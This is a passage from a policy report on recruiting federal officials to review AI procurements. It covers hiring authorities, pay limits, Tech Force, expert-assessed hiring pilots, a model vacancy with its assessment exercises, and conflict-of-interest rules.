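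An experienced claims examiner would quickly see why a model mishandles claims from people with several part-time jobs. But the examiner would have to learn both contracting and testing, which would take longer than either of the other retraining paths. All three officials were also discussing how to adopt AI, not how to recruit people to challenge it. Their argument is a good reason to include an examiner on the team, but a weaker reason to make the examiner the lead reviewer.

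The best hire depends on who already works at the agency. Every agency that buys AI has contracting officers, but many have nobody who can test a model. An agency with no testers should hire a technologist first and have a contracting officer work closely with them. If it can borrow testers from a central pool, it would do better to hire a contracting specialist who is good with numbers, because someone has to turn the testers' findings into contract terms.

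### Seven ways to fill the job

The usual federal hiring process took 101 days in fiscal 2024, according to the *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Governmentwide Implementation Plan* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). OPM wants to cut that to 80 days. Agencies have several alternatives to this process, some of which they can combine.

| Route | Speed | Pay limit in 2026 | Length of service | What recruits usually bring and lack |
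|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion from within | Usually fastest | $197,200 salary | Permanent | Knowledge of the agency, often of its purchasing, and a reputation; often lack technical literacy |
| Direct-hire authority | Skips ranking of applicants, but not public notice or a skills test | $197,200 salary | Permanent or fixed-term | Technical or contracting skill, depending on the post; lack a reputation in the agency |
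| Senior technical post | Slower, since the agency needs a slot from OPM | $209,600 or $228,000 salary | Usually permanent | Deep expertise and high rank; may lack acquisition knowledge |
| Fixed-term appointment | Similar to ordinary hiring, or faster with direct hire | $197,200 salary | Up to 10 years for some technical posts | Technical skill; may lack acquisition knowledge |
| Loan from a university or nonprofit | The two employers sign an agreement | Home employer's salary, with negotiable cost-sharing | Two years, plus two more | Specialist knowledge; usually lack acquisition knowledge |
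| Fellowship | Tied to the program's intake | Usually the General Schedule limit | Often two years | Recent technical training; lack acquisition knowledge and rank |
| US Tech Force | About 500 at work within a year of launch | Agencies set and pay the salary | One to two years | Current technical skill; lack acquisition knowledge and rank |

*January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025) sets out the salary limits. The higher limit for senior technical posts applies only if OPM has certified the agency's appraisal system for those posts.

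Direct hire suits either kind of candidate. OPM grants this authority when agencies face a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. According to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*, it currently covers AI posts from GS-9 to GS-15 and contracting posts from GS-11 to GS-15, and runs to the end of 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner. An agency can appoint any qualified applicant without ranking them all or applying veterans' preference, the legal advantage for former service members. Government Executive (2024) reported that agencies had hired many people to work on AI this way, but gave no total. There appears to be no public count of how many of them review purchases.

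Government Executive (2024) reported that a separate authority lets agencies fill jobs that support AI work, but not technical AI jobs, for up to two years. Agencies could use it to hire a contracting specialist for a busy period. The ten-year appointments that OPM has allowed since 2023 suit oversight better, because the official could follow a system from the first statement of need through several renewals.

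Before advertising a job, an agency should check whether it already employs someone suitable, which can be hard. For example, when GAO finished an audit in December 2023, the Pentagon had defined AI work roles but had not coded them in its personnel systems, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce*.

### Results from Tech Force, fellowships and loans

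The Trump administration launched Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies, with a goal of 1,000 people in the first group. Mahmood counts more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. By May 2026 OPM had hired about 200 people but only 10 had started work, and about 60 had started by June, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, OPM's director, said in November that it had about 500 Tech Force engineers.

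Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's CIO, blamed lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the federal program that reviews the security of cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. His agency then temporarily put him on leave, which may have discouraged candidates for oversight jobs that require them to raise objections.

OPM expected most large agencies to have Tech Force teams of 30 to 40 people, under managers from the private sector. In June, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) described the Pentagon's own branch. The published totals do not separate people who build systems from people who check them. A benefits office that received 30 engineers could assign one to the contracting office to run tests and learn how a solicitation works.

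Older fellowships still supply some people. The U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year program for early-career technologists, graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). OPM also wants early-career workers to make up at least 33% of all outside hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). That should help agencies with an aging technical workforce, but a 25-year-old fellow will struggle to make a senior program manager postpone a launch. Fellows are more useful running tests for an official who can insist that the results be acted on.

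The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow an expert from a university, a nonprofit or another level of government. Borrowed staff usually stay on their home employer's payroll, and they can work part-time. Those at the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a GSA unit that studies whether government programs work, have worked anywhere from 5% to 100% of full time. A statistician could spend one day a week designing tests for a benefits office while keeping a university post.

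Agencies rarely borrow staff from other employers. HSToday reported that borrowed staff made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at the agencies GAO examined in *Personnel Mobility Program*, which covers staff loans from fiscal 2016 to 2020. Officials at those agencies liked the flexible hours and low cost, but mentioned salary limits, little awareness of the program and employers' reluctance to lend people.

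Agencies can also misuse loans of staff. HUD's inspector general found that the department had abused them to get around other hiring rules. According to the report, *HUD Did Not Effectively Negotiate, Execute, or Manage Its Agreements*, staff ignored requirements, altered standard documents and withheld information from decision makers. Agencies that borrow experts to enforce contract terms should first make sure the loan agreements follow the rules.

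### Letting experts choose the experts

For years, federal applicants mostly rated their own skills in a questionnaire, and a human resources specialist used the answers and a resume to decide who was qualified. Federal News Network cited GSA data showing that 90% of competitive job postings open to the public relied solely on such questionnaires. An applicant who claims to be an expert in machine learning scores well, and the specialist may not know enough to question the claim.

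In 2019 OPM and the U.S. Digital Service tested an alternative hiring process in which experts in the job decide which applicants are qualified. The experts first spend two days with human resources staff and the hiring manager defining the skills needed and writing interview questions. Two experts then read each resume separately. Applicants who pass go through up to two assessments, each with a different expert. The agency then applies veterans' preference and sends the hiring manager a list of qualified applicants.

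U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) compares the first two pilots with earlier hiring at the same departments.

| Department | Method | Qualified applicants | Selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | Earlier hiring | 124 | 3 | 2% |
| Health and Human Services | Experts | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Interior | Earlier hiring | 73 | 0 | 0% |
| Interior | Experts | 25 | 13 | 52% |

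Managers made their first selections within 11 to 16 days of getting the list, compared with a government-wide average of 37 days. The improvement is large, but the pilots were not a controlled experiment. Interior's comparison rests on a single earlier attempt to hire, and the U.S. Digital Service managed both pilots itself. The figures also don't measure how well the people selected later did the job.

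More than 100 to 200 applications would have overwhelmed the eight to ten experts, so the announcements closed on the day they reached 100 applicants, after only two days. The U.S. Digital Service acknowledged that this favors people who apply fast or hear about the job early.

Later rounds allow a comparison of technical and contracting jobs. U.S. Digital Service's *Results* lists 6,450 applicants in total, of whom 933 qualified, 406 were selected and 274 accepted. In one shared search for data scientists, managers selected 105 of the 107 qualified applicants for 62 vacancies, but only 50 accepted. In a search for junior contract specialists, 203 applicants qualified, managers selected 30 and 25 accepted. Selected data scientists were therefore much less likely to accept than selected contract specialists. The results do not explain why, and the shared search might have selected some candidates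 more than once. Better tests would not solve the problem if candidates decline because of low salaries or slow offers.

Since 30 September 2025, agencies generally have not been allowed to use self-ratings to rank applicants for jobs above GS-4, but they have been slow to adopt replacements. OPM reported that 34.3% of the relevant announcements used technical or off-the-shelf assessments in early 2026, against a fiscal-year target of 75% of positions. Many agencies lack the money and expertise to write their own tests, and OPM's standard tests measure general abilities such as reasoning and reading. Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Elevates Tech Over Reading Skills For New Hires* points out that hands-on tests are also expensive.

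U.S. Digital Service's *Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessments* recommends these assessments for filling at least five vacancies in the same role because of the work they take, which is a problem for an agency hiring one AI reviewer. Five agencies could share one search, with each providing contracting and testing experts. An agency hiring alone could instead use direct hire and borrow two assessors. OPM's *Guidance on Use of Hiring Assessments when Utilizing Direct Hire Authority* (2026) calls for at least one skills-based assessment even for direct hires, and accepts work samples and structured interviews.

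### A model vacancy

Suppose the benefits office recruits a senior reviewer for AI purchases at GS-15, on a permanent appointment. The reviewer would review every draft solicitation for AI that could be high-impact, write the contract terms needed to fix any problems, sit on the team that evaluates offers, and follow each system until its contract ends. They would receive test results directly from vendors and could order retests within an annual budget of, say, $200,000. At least 80% of the job would be reviewing, so that promotional work and compliance reports do not crowd it out.

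The reviewer would report to the chief AI officer, or to the deputy secretary's staff if the chief AI officer also runs the office that buys the AI. A GS-15 grade would put the reviewer level with many program managers. An agency where much more senior managers run the purchase of systems, as at the Pentagon, should consider a senior technical post instead.

The job announcement should state the official's reporting line, retest budget and right to test data. Good candidates will want to know whether the agency intends them to have any influence, and the official can cite the announcement if a program office later disputes these terms. The announcement should not require a particular degree, although the National Fair Housing Alliance's benchmark for chief AI officers does. Applicants could instead submit one test they designed or criticized and describe one government purchase they worked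 on as a buyer, vendor or reviewer.

#### The work sample

Finalists have two hours to review an eight-page draft solicitation for the claims model and a four-page vendor test report. The solicitation gives credit for "demonstrated accuracy," allows the vendor to keep claims files, and gives the agency no right to a retest after an update. The vendor reports that its model sorted 960 of 1,000 claims correctly. A table near the end of the report shows that the model correctly sorted only 33 of 60 claims from people with irregular work histories. According to a footnote, the developers used the same 1,000 claims to choose the best of 12 versions.

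The papers should also include something odd but harmless, such as an unusual but lawful payment schedule, to test whether the candidate can leave it alone.

Each finalist writes the program manager a one-page memo with the three most important changes and the exact wording for each. Candidates earn some credit for noticing that 33 out of 60 is poor, and more for writing a requirement for that group and a right to test compliance on claims the vendor has not seen. A contracting specialist and a technical expert score the memos separately, without seeing the candidates' names. They should set a minimum score for each skill, with a lower minimum for the skill the agency plans to teach.

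Current AI models can write a competent critique of a solicitation, so a memo written at home would reveal little about the applicant. The agency could have applicants write the memo under supervision and without AI. Alternatively, it could allow AI and then question finalists for 15 minutes about what the model missed, which is closer to the job.

#### The interview exercise

An experienced manager then plays the head of the program office for 20 minutes. The manager has read the memo and refuses the retest clause. The deputy secretary has promised a launch in the spring, the vendor says no other customer has asked for retests, and the candidate is new. The manager offers a compromise in which the vendor tests its own updates and sends a summary.

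Halfway through, the manager mentions that examiners will handle all claims from people with irregular work histories by hand for the first six months. This should change the candidate's position. A good candidate would ask for that commitment in writing, agree that the poor results need not delay the launch, and still want the right to retest the model before it takes over those claims. A weak candidate would drop the clause to end the argument or repeat the original objection unchanged.

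Every finalist should face the same script, and the assessors should score whether the candidate asked for evidence, offered a way to launch on time, and calmly explained who would decide if the two sides could not agree. The exercise is limited because it is easier to stand up to an actor than to someone who can damage your career. References can help if the agency asks a former colleague about a time the candidate objected and turned out to be wrong.

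### The pay gap

Mahmood cites data showing that the median software engineer at leading AI companies earns more than $500,000 a year. The top General Schedule salary is about 39% of that. Agencies can narrow the gap a little with bonuses, generally up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval. A reviewer on $170,000 could therefore receive $212,500 without that approval, though total pay for most employees cannot exceed $253,100. OPM can also approve higher "critical pay" for particular posts, and Hinton (2025), in *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*, invited agencies to request it.

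Comparing government pay with pay at AI companies exaggerates how hard this job is to fill, because a reviewer does not need to be able to build a leading model. The agency can recruit people who test models at banks, hospitals and insurers, where pay is usually lower. A contracting specialist already on the General Schedule might get a raise by taking the job.

The United Kingdom has tried to narrow its own pay gap by giving specialist digital staff allowances on top of their civil service grade. But the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half the roles advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns went unfilled in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has gone beyond the usual allowances. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, including a technical allowance. The top figure, roughly $190,000,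 was below the US General Schedule limit, yet the institute has hired researchers from leading AI companies. Interesting work and strong colleagues evidently make up for some lost income, but reading solicitations for a benefits office will attract fewer people than testing the newest models.

### Vendor ties and security clearances

People who know the AI industry often have a financial stake in it. Federal law bars government employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, with exceptions for small holdings, and ethics rules generally bar them for a year from matters involving a recent employer. Mahmood notes that experts hesitate to join the government because they may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

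Recusal can leave an agency without its reviewer when it most needs one. If three vendors compete to supply a claims model and the reviewer owns a substantial stake in one, the reviewer has to stay out of the whole competition, because criticizing the other two would help that vendor. Before making an offer, the agency should therefore compare finalists' holdings and former employers with its list of likely vendors. It also needs a named substitute for any conflicts that remain.

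Conflicts of interest are an even greater problem with part-time experts. Mahmood proposes a Tech Force Reserve whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. That could work for an engineer from a hospital, but one from a large cloud company would have to avoid so many purchases that the agency would get little oversight. An academic on loan to an agency may depend on a laboratory that a vendor helps to fund. *Governing by Assignment*, a Stanford study of such loans, discusses their conflicts of interest but also recommends using the loans to improve contract management.

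Candidates should also learn about the rules that apply after they leave. For a year after they leave, officials in senior technical posts who earned a basic salary of at least $197,220 face limits on contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf. These limits protect the agency from a reviewer who hopes to sell to it, but make the best-paid posts less attractive to people who plan to return to industry.

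A reviewer at the benefits office would need a background check, since claims files contain medical records, but probably not a security clearance. Defense and intelligence jobs often require a clearance, which can take months, and a candidate may accept another offer in the meantime. Agencies can lose fewer candidates by requiring a clearance only where the work demands it and by starting recruits on unclassified purchases.

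### Recruiting after the 2025 cuts

In March 2025 GSA closed 18F, its in-house technology consultancy. 18F built software for agencies and helped them write contracts and oversee vendors, so its staff had the combination of skills that AI oversight needs. The month before, agencies had dismissed thousands of probationary employees, many of them recent hires. People who join through direct hire normally serve a year's probation too. A technologist who already has a secure job has good reason to worry that they could be dismissed for objecting to an important purchase during that year.

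The government is now trying to replace some of the staff it lost. *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that OPM returned in 2026 to methods the Biden administration had also used, including job sites for students and postings shared by several agencies. FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (2026) reports that a Treasury unit is recruiting IT professionals again. Former federal employees could be good reviewers if they are willing to come back, since they know the procurement system and need less training.

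The cuts also make the job itself harder. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said the department no longer had the resources to keep a person checking AI's work, and that AI agents with minimal privileges should do more of the work alone. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported that an official from Customs and Border Protection disagreed with removing the human check. If Rojas is right about the shortage, reviewers can no longer assume that a person will catch a model's mistakes, so the tests they write into the contract matter more.

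GAO, which audits federal agencies, also wants to hire people with these skills. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes faster hiring for specialties such as AI, data science and cybersecurity, and more AI training for its staff. GAO has lost many people from its IT unit. The article gives no hiring target, so it is unclear how much auditing capacity GAO will gain. A stronger GAO could help agency reviewers by asking program offices about reviewers' objections that the offices ignored, but it could also hire those reviewers away.

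### Terms that end too soon

Two-year appointments attract people who would never join the civil service permanently and who bring recent knowledge of a field that changes quickly. However, a Tech Force engineer may leave before the vendor delivers anything, and the short tenures of many chief AI officers create the same problem for oversight.

Agencies can make good use of engineers on short terms by giving them work they can finish before they leave. An engineer could build the test set for a claims model in six months, run the vendors' systems against it during the competition, and train a permanent colleague to repeat the test. The permanent official should be responsible for raising any objection from the start and should attend the meetings where the engineer presents the results, so that the program office gets used to answering to the person who will still be there when the contract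 comes up for renewal.
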